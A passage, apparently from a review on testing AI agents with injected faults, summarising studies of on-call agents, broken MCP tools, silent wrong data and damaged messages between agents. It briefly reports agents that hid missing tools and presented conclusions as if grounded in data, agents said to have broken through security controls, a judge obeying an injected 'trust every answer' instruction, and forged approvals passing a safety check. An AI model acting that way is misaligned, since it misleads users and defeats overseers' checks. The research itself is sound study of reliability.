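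A limited version is already in use. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that Claude has for several months been the first responder when the system that builds and tests the company's code fails. In one case, about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced the problem to a setting someone had turned on that morning and said the change was safe to reverse. An employee then reversed it. Anthropic sells Claude, and a mistake in an internal test system does less harm than one in a service that customers use.

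Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies to Tane that putting an agent on call means using it as control automation, software that acts to keep a system healthy. AWS's DNS automation and health checks also fit that description, although he doesn't mention them. He considers AI agents the most complex software ever built. Agents need that complexity to handle many kinds of problem, but it also makes their behaviour harder to predict. He points to the crash of Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which unexpected behaviour of complex control systems played a part. Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents, but he worries about the rare one that is too hard for them, in which their attempted repairs make the system worse before any human is involved. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the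 agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

Both expect agents to handle routine problems, but they disagree about whether an agent will recognise a hard one before it acts. Tane's design offers some protection, since he wants agents to propose most repairs as code changes for an engineer to approve. But approving a repair at 3 a.m. requires somebody to be awake, which he hopes to avoid. Hochstein's scenario is a forecast, and he doesn't cite an on-call agent that has behaved this way. His evidence is a talk by OpenAI about agents that broke through security controls to reach their goals.

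Researchers have begun to test AI operators on systems with injected faults. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems on live Kubernetes systems. Ordinary chaos tools are poorly suited to such tests because, if a tool keeps shutting down a program, the only real repair is to stop the tool. *SREGym* therefore mostly uses lasting defects, such as a wrong network port, and hides the injection software from the agents. Each agent attempted every problem three times, with a limit of 30 minutes. The table shows how often each agent both identified the cause and repaired the system, with and without brief, unrelated disturbances.

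| Agent and model | No disturbances | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 54% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 53% | 46% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27% | 27% |

The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause, even when it was one of the disturbances. They did worst on 13 problems of types missing from earlier benchmarks. Claude Code solved 28% of these without disturbances and 49% with them. Disturbances are unlikely to help an agent, so the sample is probably too small for precise figures. Stronger models have also appeared since.

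Clark and colleagues reproduced a retry storm in one problem. They set a hotel-booking application to give up on calls after 0.05 seconds and retry up to 30 times, sent it 3,000 requests a second, and briefly overloaded its processors. On the metastable problems, agents reliably found the fault in the application's settings, but none connected it with the resource shortage that had triggered the failure.

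Agents often repaired systems they had misdiagnosed, succeeding in 22% to 62% of those cases depending on the agent and the disturbances. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. On a test system the extra attempts only take time, but in production each would be a change based on a wrong diagnosis, which is how Hochstein's incident would begin. The final score depends on whether the system ends up healthy, so it doesn't measure the damage from failed attempts. The agents also had no way to page a human, which leaves the central part of Tane's proposal untested.

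Odmark and colleagues include damage in their score, which gives 20% for detecting the fault, 30% for diagnosing it, 30% for fixing it and 20% for not breaking anything else. An agent can score 80% while causing a new failure, which is generous for an operator with access to production. Their system also has a safeguard against repeated bad repairs. It saves the state of the cluster before a risky change, monitors the service for some seconds afterward and undoes the change if the service gets worse. After two reversals, the next attempt has to wait for a human. The safeguard covers only changes to a single resource, and undoing a change would not end a metastable failure that the change had already set off.

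## AI agents whose tools return errors, delays or wrong data

An AI agent's tools can fail in the same ways as the online shop's recommendation service. A tool may return an error, answer late, never answer, or return data that looks normal but is wrong. The shop's engineers decide in advance what the web server should do in each case. In an agent, a language model reads whatever came back and chooses whether to try again, use a different tool, give up or answer anyway.

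Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for requests and replies that works with any vendor's software. An MCP client in the agent sends a tool's name and arguments to the MCP server that provides the tool, and the server returns a result or an error. Because every tool uses the same format, an experimenter can place a program between the client and server to change the replies without modifying the client or the server.

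*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, by a team led by Antonio Ken Iannillo of the University of Luxembourg, describes such a program, called MCP-Injector. It is a proxy, which behaves like a server towards the agent and like a client towards the real server. For each call it reads the request, decides whether to inject a fault, alters or passes on the reply, and records what it did. It can cause six faults:

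| Fault | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Minor mistake | The real result, with one character changed in about 8% of the words |
| Incorrect output | The real result, with about 35% of the words replaced by random values |
| Invalid output | A result of the wrong type, such as a number instead of text |
| Explicit error | An error message and no result |
| Delayed response | The real result, 30 seconds late |
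| Silent drop | Nothing, so the call hangs |

A permanent fault recurs on every call, a transient fault affects one call, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. The right response depends on the kind of fault. Suppose a task needs five tool calls and each attempt has a 20% chance of a transient fault. An agent that never retries completes 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its tasks. If it tries each call up to three times, each call has a 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, chance of succeeding, and the agent completes 96% of its tasks. Retrying doesn't help with a permanent fault, so the agent has to find another tool or tell the user that it can't do the task.

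### A fault mix drawn from bug reports

Iannillo's team counted faults that people had reported, whereas testers usually inject faults that seem plausible to them. The team took 1,774 public GitHub repositories of MCP servers and collected up to 200 recent discussion threads from each. After removing duplicates, threads about build problems and threads in other languages, they had 57,240 left. GPT-4o sorted these by the type and persistence of the failure, and two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand to check the sorting.

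About three quarters of the threads did not describe a failure. The team used 13,824 that did, and set each fault's probability to its share of those threads. For example, 9,075 of them described a permanent explicit error, so MCP-Injector picks that fault 66% of the time. Permanent faults make up 91% of the mix, intermittent faults 8% and transient faults less than 1%.

The researchers call this a stress profile because lasting, reproducible faults are over-represented on GitHub. People rarely file a report when a tool fails for ten seconds and recovers. The counts also show how common each fault is relative to the others, but not how often tools fail. MCP-Injector picked a fault at the first tool call of every run in the fault condition, and 395 of those 450 runs encountered at least one. The results therefore describe what happens after a fault occurs, and can't be used to estimate how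 much work an agent would lose in normal use.

The calibration works poorly for intermittent faults. The team used the ratio of intermittent to permanent fault reports to set how often intermittent faults should occur, which gave a 2.2% chance per call for explicit errors. But the number of people who report an intermittent fault doesn't measure how often it occurs. Half of the runs made at most two tool calls, so intermittent faults almost never occurred, and 99.5% of the 1,905 faults that MCP-Injector caused were permanent.

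### What permanent faults did to the agents

The experiment used 25 tasks, each relying on tools from one MCP server, such as a map service or a unit converter. Two models attempted each task three times in each of three agent frameworks under each of three conditions: without the proxy, with a proxy that changed nothing, and with a proxy that injected faults. This made 1,350 runs in total. Scores were about the same with the inactive proxy as without it, so the proxy itself did little or no harm.

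GPT-4o mini graded each answer five times, and the team used the median. With faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23, a drop of 60%. The agents still finished 93% of the runs, compared with 98% without faults, so an operator who measured steady state by the share of tasks finished would have seen only a small drop. In 56% of the faulted runs, the agent produced a partly degraded answer.

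Much of the lost quality was unavoidable. Each fault in the mix applies to all the agent's tools, so after a permanent error on the first call, no tool worked. One of the frameworks switched to a different tool after 68% of failures, but the new tool was usually broken too. In a map task, an agent sensibly told the user that it couldn't query the tool and offered to try another approach, but it scored zero on every measure. The 60% drop therefore reflects both the agents' mistakes and tasks that no agent could have done properly. The test also made the tools fail completely, whereas most of the experiments on cloud services left something working.

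In the reasoning that the researchers examined, none of the agents identified a fault as permanent. They guessed that they had used the wrong format, changed the request slightly and tried again. In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and in one run it retried 12 times.

### Plausible answers without the tools

In 27 of the 450 faulted runs, the agent gave a plausible answer without evidence from its tools. One agent did every unit conversion from memory, and the grader gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. The same thing happened in 21 of the 450 runs with the inactive proxy, so faults were not the main cause. But breaking the tools has little effect on an agent that ignores them, so these runs make the agents look more resilient than they are. When the researchers gave no credit for such answers, the drop in task fulfilment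 grew from 58% to 63%.

Iannillo's *ChaosLLM* had reported the same problem in a pilot of 225 runs on three OpenAI models (GPT-4, a smaller version of it, and o3). The five tasks were simple, such as converting €150 to dollars at a given rate. When a tool never responded, o3 answered correctly in 9 of 15 runs and the other two models in 3 of 15 each. In all of these correct runs, the agent never called the blocked tool. Skipping the tool is harmless for arithmetic, but not if the user needs today's exchange rate.

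Agents can also replace a missing tool with others without disclosing it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task on a university's financial-aid site in which the researchers removed the tool for reading an application. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o called other tools instead, then reported their conclusions as if they had read the application.

### Model size and agent framework

The MCP-Injector experiment tested two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. The larger has about six times as many parameters, but it kept no larger share of its normal score under faults. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. The agents as a whole kept about 0.4 of their normal score, so differences at the ends of this interval would mean keeping almost nothing or nearly twice as much. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a benefit from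 size.

The larger model also finished fewer of the faulted runs, 91% compared with 96% for the smaller one. About half of that gap was also present in runs without faults, and 18 of the larger model's 20 unfinished runs ran out of time. Both models ran on a single desktop computer with a fairly small limit on how much text they could handle at once, so the hardware may explain part of the difference.

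The frameworks differed somewhat more. Agents built with LangChain lost the fewest points. Compared with them, agents using the framework from MCP-Bench, the benchmark that supplied the tasks, lost 0.93 points more, and those using OpenAI's Agents SDK lost 0.84 points more. Only the MCP-Bench difference was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.048, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Agents using the MCP-Bench framework also made more tool calls and so met 8.6 faults per run, against 2.3 for LangChain. LangChain's agents answered without tools most often, in 14 of 150 faulted runs, an approach that can earn a high score when every tool is broken. The researchers call the evidence on frameworks suggestive.

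### When a retry or another tool can help

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested milder faults. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o booked meetings and flights, handled support tickets and placed orders. Between 15% and 20% of tool calls failed, and many of these failures, such as timeouts and rate limits, were ones the agents could fix by retrying. A program checked the final state of the system, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking, so the results didn't depend on an AI grader.

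Success fell by 7.5% for agents with a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and by 10% for agents that also wrote reflections on their failures. The simple agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective ones from 35 of 52. Gupta suggests that reflection may make faults worse, but with samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. The benchmark's best-known result, a fall from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the tasks, not from injecting faults.

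In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 400 tasks from a set of 270 simulated tools and broke one tool in each task. The broken tool returned either an error message or well-formed but wrong data, such as a negative stock count, on one call or on every call. In three quarters of the tasks, another tool or chain of tools could do its job. The rest had no substitute, so if the fault was permanent, an agent passed by ending the task properly. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the models completed, with a standard prompt and with one that warned them that tools might fail.

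| Model and prompt | No fault | Error, one call | Error, every call | Wrong data, one call | Wrong data, every call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77 | 49 | 27 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, alerted | 76 | 76 | 40 | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71 | 60 | 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, alerted | 69 | 65 | 43 | 43 | 34 |

An agent only needs to retry when an error affects a single call. Such errors eliminated more than a third of Sonnet 4.6's successes, and the alert restored nearly all of them, so the model could retry but often didn't unless alerted. Working around a permanently broken tool was harder, even with the alert. Zhu and colleagues found that resilience improved with size across the models they tested, but 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task success. An improvement that small would be easy to miss in an experiment with two models.

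### How the error message reaches the model

An agent framework determines where an error appears in the model's input. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether that placement matters, using 13 downloadable models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They sorted errors by what the agent should do next. It should repeat the call after a brief network failure, correct the arguments if they were wrong, and stop and tell the user if permission was denied.

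A tool's error normally appears in its reply to the agent. When it did, five of the six models in Woo and colleagues' main experiment repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then deleted the failed call and its reply, and described the failure in a note added to the user's original request. With this change, the same five models responded correctly almost every time.

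With the failed call deleted, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools after errors that it could not fix. It stopped in 0 of 60 cases, even when the note ended with an order not to call any tool again. When the researchers put a new message after the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60. They therefore chose to keep the failed call and add the note as a new user message. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly 95% of the time with the error left in the tool's reply, 2% with the failed call deleted, and 100% with the new message.

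Woo and colleagues built this method into the software that runs the model and tested it on Zhu's tasks. Success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The software had to recognise each error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 30% of them. When a version of the software was given the exact fault the test had injected, success rose by another 17 to 19 points. Tool builders could supply that information. MCP lets a server mark a reply as an error, but an audit cited by Woo and colleagues found that such fields never stated the cause or how to fix it.

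These results make the suggestive difference between frameworks in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* more believable, because changing only the placement altered what the same model did. They don't show that the models can diagnose a fault, because the note states the correct next step and the experiment largely measured whether the model followed it. The advice can also be dangerous, since a payment that timed out may have gone through, and repeating it is safe only if the tool is idempotent.

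### Wrong data with no error message

Agents handle silent faults much worse than explicit errors, which at least signal that something is wrong. A silent fault returns a result that looks normal but is false or incomplete. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models with unclear requests, altered tool descriptions, runtime problems and corrupted tool output, and the corrupted output did the most damage. In Iannillo's pilot, the agents usually rejected a result that was obviously garbled. When the result was only slightly off, they gave a wrong final answer in 24 of 45 runs according to the results table, or 26 according to the text.

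Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents notice faults in their tools' replies. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated trading, travel and other systems, with one fault in each faulted run. Silent faults returned wrong data by changing a number by 20% to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. Agents treated the reply as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of those with a silent fault. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs without an injected fault, partly because the simulated tools produce ordinary errors. If that background rate was the same in the faulted runs, the agents actually detected about 88% of the explicit errors and 44% of the silent faults.

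Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models from the same company without this reasoning. They changed their next step 10.4 points more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well. Adding an instruction to the prompt to check each result made no difference to detection. Zhu's alert did help, perhaps because it was worded differently or because the models tested with it were stronger.

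In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often wrong data ended up in the final answer. They gave 14 models a web search, a second model to summarise documents, and a program to run code for arithmetic, then replaced the key fact in each result with a plausible false one. They also counted the cases in which the model had answered correctly without the tool, because using the false data is most clearly a mistake when the model already knew the answer.

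| Tool | Final answer used the false data | The same, where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after receiving corrupted search results. Yang and colleagues also gave a smaller set of search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These stronger models used the false answer about half the time overall, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

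When two Qwen models gave a false result from the code tool as their answer, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. But across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that used false data came with a warning, and most of those warnings came from one model, Muse.

### How much an agent should trust its tools

People give agents tools because a model's memory is incomplete and out of date, so an agent that overruled its tools whenever they contradicted its memory would gain little from them. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether agents make this mistake. In 750 tasks from fields such as finance and medicine, the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers, and the tool's value counts as correct. The best of 19 models, Grok 4.3, used its tools properly in 86% of these tasks.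 In most of the tasks it failed, it never called the tool.

An agent that always called its tools and believed everything they returned would get a perfect score on these 750 tasks and the worst possible score in Yang's experiment, so neither score alone measures judgement. A test of judgement needs a tool that is right in some runs and wrong in others, and some way for the agent to tell the difference. Yang and colleagues came close to this when they tested instructions with both correct and false tool results. Telling the agent to verify conflicting results with further tool calls cut its use of false code output from 40.2% to 30.4%, while accuracy with correct output stayed at 99.9%. The same instruction cut the use of false web search results only from 75.4% to 70.0%.

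An agent can check a result only if better evidence is available. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave data-analysis agents false results in 118 tasks, which lowered their success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points. Ordinary retries helped when the fault occurred once, but when it recurred, agents sometimes checked and still gave the wrong answer. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports a more encouraging result for single faults. The study took question-answering runs that had succeeded, corrupted one important tool result, and let all later calls work normally. In 87.5% of the runs judged, the agent still reached the correct answer, mostly without mentioning the bad result.

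An agent may also use a false value before it sees any evidence against it. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) corrupted facts such as the return date of a flight booking and recorded when the agent first saw something that contradicted the false value. In 44 runs the agent relied on the false value and saw the contradiction at some point, but it saw the contradiction before first using the value in only 17 of them. In the other 27 runs, the agent had not yet looked for the evidence when it first used the value. An instruction to weigh conflicting evidence wouldn't help in those runs, but a rule to reread the record before acting on it might.

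It is unclear whether stronger models will solve the problem. In Yang's experiment, larger models generally used false data less, though not with every tool. But *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that when agents could consult a trained classifier, stronger language models adopted its output more completely, even when they could have done better by other means. Ordinary code can catch some bad values, such as a negative stock count, before a model reads them, but it can't catch a plausible wrong price.

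### Comparing runs when the agent itself varies

A conventional program usually responds to the same fault in much the same way. An agent may act differently from one run to the next even without a fault, because its model generates text partly at random. Kraishan ran the same tasks repeatedly without faults and found that two runs ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. An experimenter who compared one normal run of each task with one faulted run would therefore seem to find damage in more than a third of the tasks, even if the fault had no effect.

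Kraishan therefore compared faulted runs with that 63.3% rather than with 100%. When a tool disappeared, only 39.9% of runs ended in the same state as a normal run, which was clearly worse. For timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong data, the difference was too small to separate from the agents' normal variation. Those faults may still be harmful, because the experiment could have missed a moderate drop. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 63% to 53% requires about 380 independent runs in each condition. Kraishan had between 273 and 379 for each fault, and they were not independent because they repeated the same 24 tasks.

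Pairing faulted runs with fault-free ones measures the effect of a fault more precisely with the same number of runs. In the MCP-Injector experiment, the average score without faults ranged from 4.8 on the hardest task to 9.9 on the easiest. To cancel out the difficulty of the task, the team matched each faulted run with a fault-free run of the same task, model and framework, and analysed the differences in score.

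For yes-or-no outcomes, only pairs whose results differ help show whether faults had an effect. With OpenAI's framework, the number of runs that gave a plausible answer without tools rose from 3 to 9 under faults, but this increase could quite easily be due to chance. It would occur if seven pairs changed in one direction and one in the other. If faults had no effect, each of these eight pairs would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (1 + 8)/2⁸, or 7%, which matches the p-value the researchers reported.

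Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is, which an average can hide. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs completes the same task twice in a row 81% of the time and eight times in a row only 43% of the time. In Gupta's travel tasks without injected faults, simple agents succeeded in 87.5% of single runs but succeeded in both of two runs on only 75% of the tasks.

The agent's choices also determine whether it encounters the fault. In the MCP-Injector experiment, 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition received no fault, often because the agent never called a tool. Excluding them increases the drop in score from 60% to 67%. But those runs also scored lower without faults, 7.61 against 8.15, so the remaining runs are not a fair sample. The team therefore based its main result on all 450. Kraishan excluded runs in which the fault never occurred, including 29% of those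 with a missing tool, so the 39.9% figure applies only to agents that tried to use that tool.

Woo and colleagues avoided the randomness by making each model always choose its most probable next word. Rerunning a conversation then reproduced it exactly, so any difference between two versions came from the way the error was delivered. Most people run agents with some randomness, though, and the experiment doesn't measure the size of the effect under those conditions.

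## Faults in model replies and in messages between agents

Besides tool failures, a team of agents can suffer faults in model replies and in the messages between agents. Each agent sends instructions to a language model over a network, and the reply may never come or may arrive damaged. The agents also send each other results in messages, which can be lost or altered on the way. Most of these messages are prose, so one with half its content missing may still look complete.

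### Altering what the model sends back

Gou Tan and colleagues built AgentChaos (2026) to break the model's replies. Agent software normally requests these over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. According to the project's page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, AgentChaos modifies the library that handles the requests. It lets the real model answer, then changes the answer before the agent reads it, so the agent's own code stays the same. It can cause six faults:

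- an error, as from an overloaded server
- a timeout
- an empty reply
- a truncated reply, cut to 30% of its length
- garbled characters
- the wrong format, such as a web page instead of text

Each of the six faults can affect either the text of a reply or the tool call in it. It can occur once, on the first three calls, at random on 30% of calls, or every time. That makes 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 settings. Eight combined faults and nine that occur at a chosen point in the run bring the total to 65.

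The table shows how many percentage points four systems lost on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, averaged over the fault settings.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (pipeline of planner, coder and debugger) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (debate between agents) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen (coder and program runner in a loop) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
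| EvoMAC (agents that revise their work repeatedly) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

MapCoder ranks last with all four models, but the other three systems change order and are never more than six points apart, so the project's page is wrong to call the ranking identical. The results therefore support a claim about pipelines but not a full ranking of designs. MapCoder was the only pipeline tested, though, so some other feature of it could explain its last place. A fifth system, a single agent that repairs software, lost less than one point, but on a different benchmark.

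Some drops were much larger than the averages. One fault early in a run cut a pipeline's success by up to 84 points, and a combination of faults cut MapCoder's success by up to 86 points.

### Why a truncated reply goes unnoticed

Truncated and empty replies did more harm than errors and timeouts. When a model service returns an error code, the agent's software normally tries again. A truncated reply comes with a success code and the remaining text is readable, so the software may treat it as complete.

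If a planner writes ten steps for a program but the coder receives only the first three, the coder has no sign that any are missing. It writes correct code for those three, and a debugger that compares the code with the same short plan finds nothing wrong. Replies also end early without fault injection. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a study of bugs in agents, gives the example of an input that happens to contain a stop sequence, a string of characters that makes the model end its reply.

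Garbled characters lowered performance by less than seven points. A model can presumably read past some wrong characters, but it can't restore steps it never received. The AgentChaos documentation still describes faults like garbled characters as the most dangerous, because they are hard to detect.

Unlike a pipeline, a system that works in a loop can run the program, which may reveal that something is missing, and ask the model again, which may bring a sound reply. If each reply has a 30% chance of arriving damaged, a pipeline of three agents gets three sound replies only 34% of the time (0.7³). A coder that tests its program and can try three times needs only one sound reply, which it gets 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), provided the tests catch every bad program. When AgentChaos damaged every reply, the difference between the designs largely disappeared.

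Truncation was also the hardest fault to diagnose afterwards. The methods the team tried identified the right type of fault in fewer than 53% of cases overall, and in only 4.3% of truncation cases. Developers tend to blame the model because an incomplete answer looks like the work of a weak model.

### One damaged handoff

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates four things that are easy to confuse when messages between agents are disturbed: where the disturbance starts, what the receiving agent sees, how the team's work changes, and whether the task fails. The receiver may see a message that is late, missing, altered, incomplete, repeated, out of date or in the wrong form. The original cause is often impossible to infer from this. In the paper's tests, a fixed network delay appeared as a late message in 58% of runs and as a timeout in 42%, and timeouts also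 had several other causes. Damaged network packets mostly had no visible effect, presumably because network software detects and resends them.

The main experiment therefore injected faults at the level of whole messages. It used 100 tasks on simulated websites, in software repair and in office work, with three models and three team layouts. In the sequential layout, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its findings to a verifier, and the verifier passes them to an agent that makes the final decision. The flat layout adds a direct path from the worker to the final agent. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor assigns the work and checks it. Zhou and colleagues ran every combination three times with each fault and three times without, and compared matched runs.

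In one run, on a simulated discussion forum, a damaged handoff passed through the team as follows:

1. The worker finished its research and sent the verifier an answer with supporting evidence.
2. The injector removed three required pieces of evidence from the message and left the rest in a valid format.
3. The verifier accepted the message, although the rules of the task called for rejection.
4. The team carried on without an error or a retry, and the run ended in failure.

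The final answer was correct, but the run failed because the scoring also required evidence for the answer, as in many of the tasks. The experiment's failure rates therefore include some correct answers that lacked support. That standard is sensible for a team with a verifier, but it produces higher failure rates than counting only wrong answers would.

About 21% of the failures with complete records were silent like this one, with no sign of trouble when the fault occurred. The share was 76% for incomplete messages and 26% for altered ones. It was zero when the handoff to the verifier never arrived or missed its deadline, because the team could tell something was missing. This pattern matches the AgentChaos results on truncated replies. The overall rate is uncertain because about a third of all failures lacked complete records.

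### When lost information can be recovered

The damage from losing a message varied greatly by stage. The table covers website administration tasks that the team completed when no fault was injected. It shows the percentage that still succeeded with DeepSeek V4 Flash after one message was lost.

| Layout | Request to the worker | Result from a tool | Handoff of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 91 | 72 | 0 |
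| Hierarchical | 95 | 63 | 0 |
| Flat | 87 | 76 | 94 |

A worker that lost a tool's result was still browsing the site and could often look again. In 82 of 110 such runs in the sequential and hierarchical layouts, the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. Browsing had ended by the time of the handoff, and no agent called a tool again. In the forum, software and office tasks, where agents did not look again, losing the request or the tool result always caused failure.

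Across all the faults, the flat layout succeeded in 53% of runs and the other two layouts in about 3%. This gap is weaker evidence about flat teams in general than it seems, because five of the six faults in the main experiment struck the handoff, where the flat layout has an extra path, and the injector left the copy on that path intact. When the fault came earlier, the layouts differed by less than one percentage point, since an extra path helps only if it carries information that the fault hasn't reached.

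The extra path also did little to prevent silent failures. They made up 52% of the remaining failures in the flat layout, compared with 19% in the sequential one, mainly because the obvious failures were gone.

The most damaging fault varied with the kind of task. In the flat layout, altered evidence caused failure in almost every shopping run but only 3% of software runs, while incomplete evidence caused failure in 53% of shopping runs and every software run. A team that tested only one of these faults on one kind of task could easily misjudge its system's weak points.

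### Which protections worked

Zhou and colleagues then tested two protections in a separate set of 1,098 runs. The first resends lost requests and ignores duplicates, much like retries and idempotent requests in ordinary services. It raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or repeated. The second checks that the required evidence is present and consistent, and fetches it again from the source if it isn't. It raised success from 56% to 100% when evidence was incomplete, and from 50% to 100% when evidence was about the wrong item. Of the 106 failures without protection, the first repaired 72 and the second repaired the other 34, with no overlap.

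In one set of tests, every faulted run in the flat layout succeeded without protection, but in 97% of them an agent had accepted bad evidence. The final score did not show these errors, but checking the evidence removed them too.

Both protections have limits. In a sequential team, they rescued all 18 runs when the fault damaged only the first handoff, and none when it also damaged the replacement. A flat team kept working until the fault reached its second path. Resending bad evidence does not help, so the team must be able to return to an undamaged source. The check also needs a list of what a complete message contains. Developers can write one for a form with fixed fields, but this is much harder for a free-text plan or argument.

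A team that fetched evidence only after a failed check made two fewer requests in each normal run than a team that always fetched it twice. This saved 13% to 15% of the total requests, and success stayed the same.

### Harmless message storms and obedient judges

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, tested 15 faults by changing agents' instructions, rewriting their output or redirecting their messages. For the tasks each system normally completed, they measured the share it still completed with a fault present. Their results also suggest that loops help systems withstand faults. When they damaged the plan, the programming pipeline MetaGPT still completed 44% to 56% of these tasks, while Table-Critic, in which a judge sends bad answers back for correction, completed more than 89%. The two systems did different tasks, which may explain some of the gap, a problem that Zhou's matched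 runs avoid.

The two studies seem to disagree about how much harm message faults do. In *MAS-FIRE*, MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its successes when messages arrived several times, went round in circles or reached the wrong agents. But these faults did not alter the messages' content, and MetaGPT has ordinary code that discards duplicates and delivers to each agent only the messages meant for it. Zhou's most damaging faults removed or changed information that the agents needed. When Jia's team removed information, MetaGPT still kept over 90% of its successes, because its agents can find what is missing in a shared pool of messages, which works much like the extra path in the flat layout.

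*MAS-FIRE* also casts doubt on the AgentChaos project's claim that architecture, not the model, determines robustness. When messages contained invented facts, MetaGPT kept 45% of its successes with GPT-5 but only 23% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. The order reversed when the injector told Table-Critic's judge to trust every answer and then put mistakes in the answers. GPT-5 followed the instruction and kept 6%, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and kept 71%. Jia and colleagues treat this as a weakness of stronger models, but a judge that ignores its instructions would be just as unreliable when they were right. Zhou's team found that changing the model repaired at most 4.5% of failures, but no model can use evidence when the only copy is gone. The earlier experiment with broken tools also found no clear effect from either model size or agent framework.

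### What a trace must record

To find the cause of a failure, engineers need a trace, a record of each step in a run. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records which agent acted and in which phase, along with every call to a model or tool. It logs each message when one agent sends it and again when another receives it, with an identifier and a hash, a short code computed from the text. The message changed on the way if the two hashes differ. If they match but the content is wrong, the sender either made the mistake or passed it on.

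Records of model replies need similar detail. AgentChaos stores both the original reply and the altered one, but outside an experiment engineers have only what the agent received. They can still record the reason the service returned for ending the reply and the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it reported generating. If the service reported 500 tokens but the agent received only 150, the reply was cut after the model wrote it.

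Even a detailed trace may not be enough to identify a fault. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent systems, removed the labels from the traces and asked language models what had gone wrong. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type in 25% of cases, compared with 9% for guessing, and both the type and the place in 22%. Its top three guesses included the true cause in 24 of 25 cases when a tool returned an error, but in only 1 of 25 when a forged approval let a forbidden request through a safety check. The forged approval was hard to detect because the trace looked the same as one with a genuine approval. To find such a fault, an engineer needs the request and the rule as well as the verdict.

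Some of the low scores came more from the method of diagnosis than from the trace. The traces listed how often an agent had repeated each call, yet DeepSeek-v4-pro flagged a possible loop in only 2 of the 25 cases that had one. A short program could have counted the repeats, but Zhang and colleagues left the comparison with such a program for later work. Giving a model a normal run of the same task for comparison helped with some faults. For Qwen3-14B, it raised recognition of oversized replies by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. It didn't help with the forged approvals.

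Comparisons with a normal run can also mislead, because agents behave so differently from run to run. Seyedghorban's team delayed a single message by one second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. The runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was under seven seconds. A few very long runs probably account for most of the average increase, and some of those might have been just as long without the delay.

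Agents rarely use the records of their own runs to stop a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The faults were not injected, and most arose early in the run. In most of the runs, the record already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. Agents noticed a problem in about a third of the runs but never removed the false information from their work.

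## AI agents interrupted in the middle of an action

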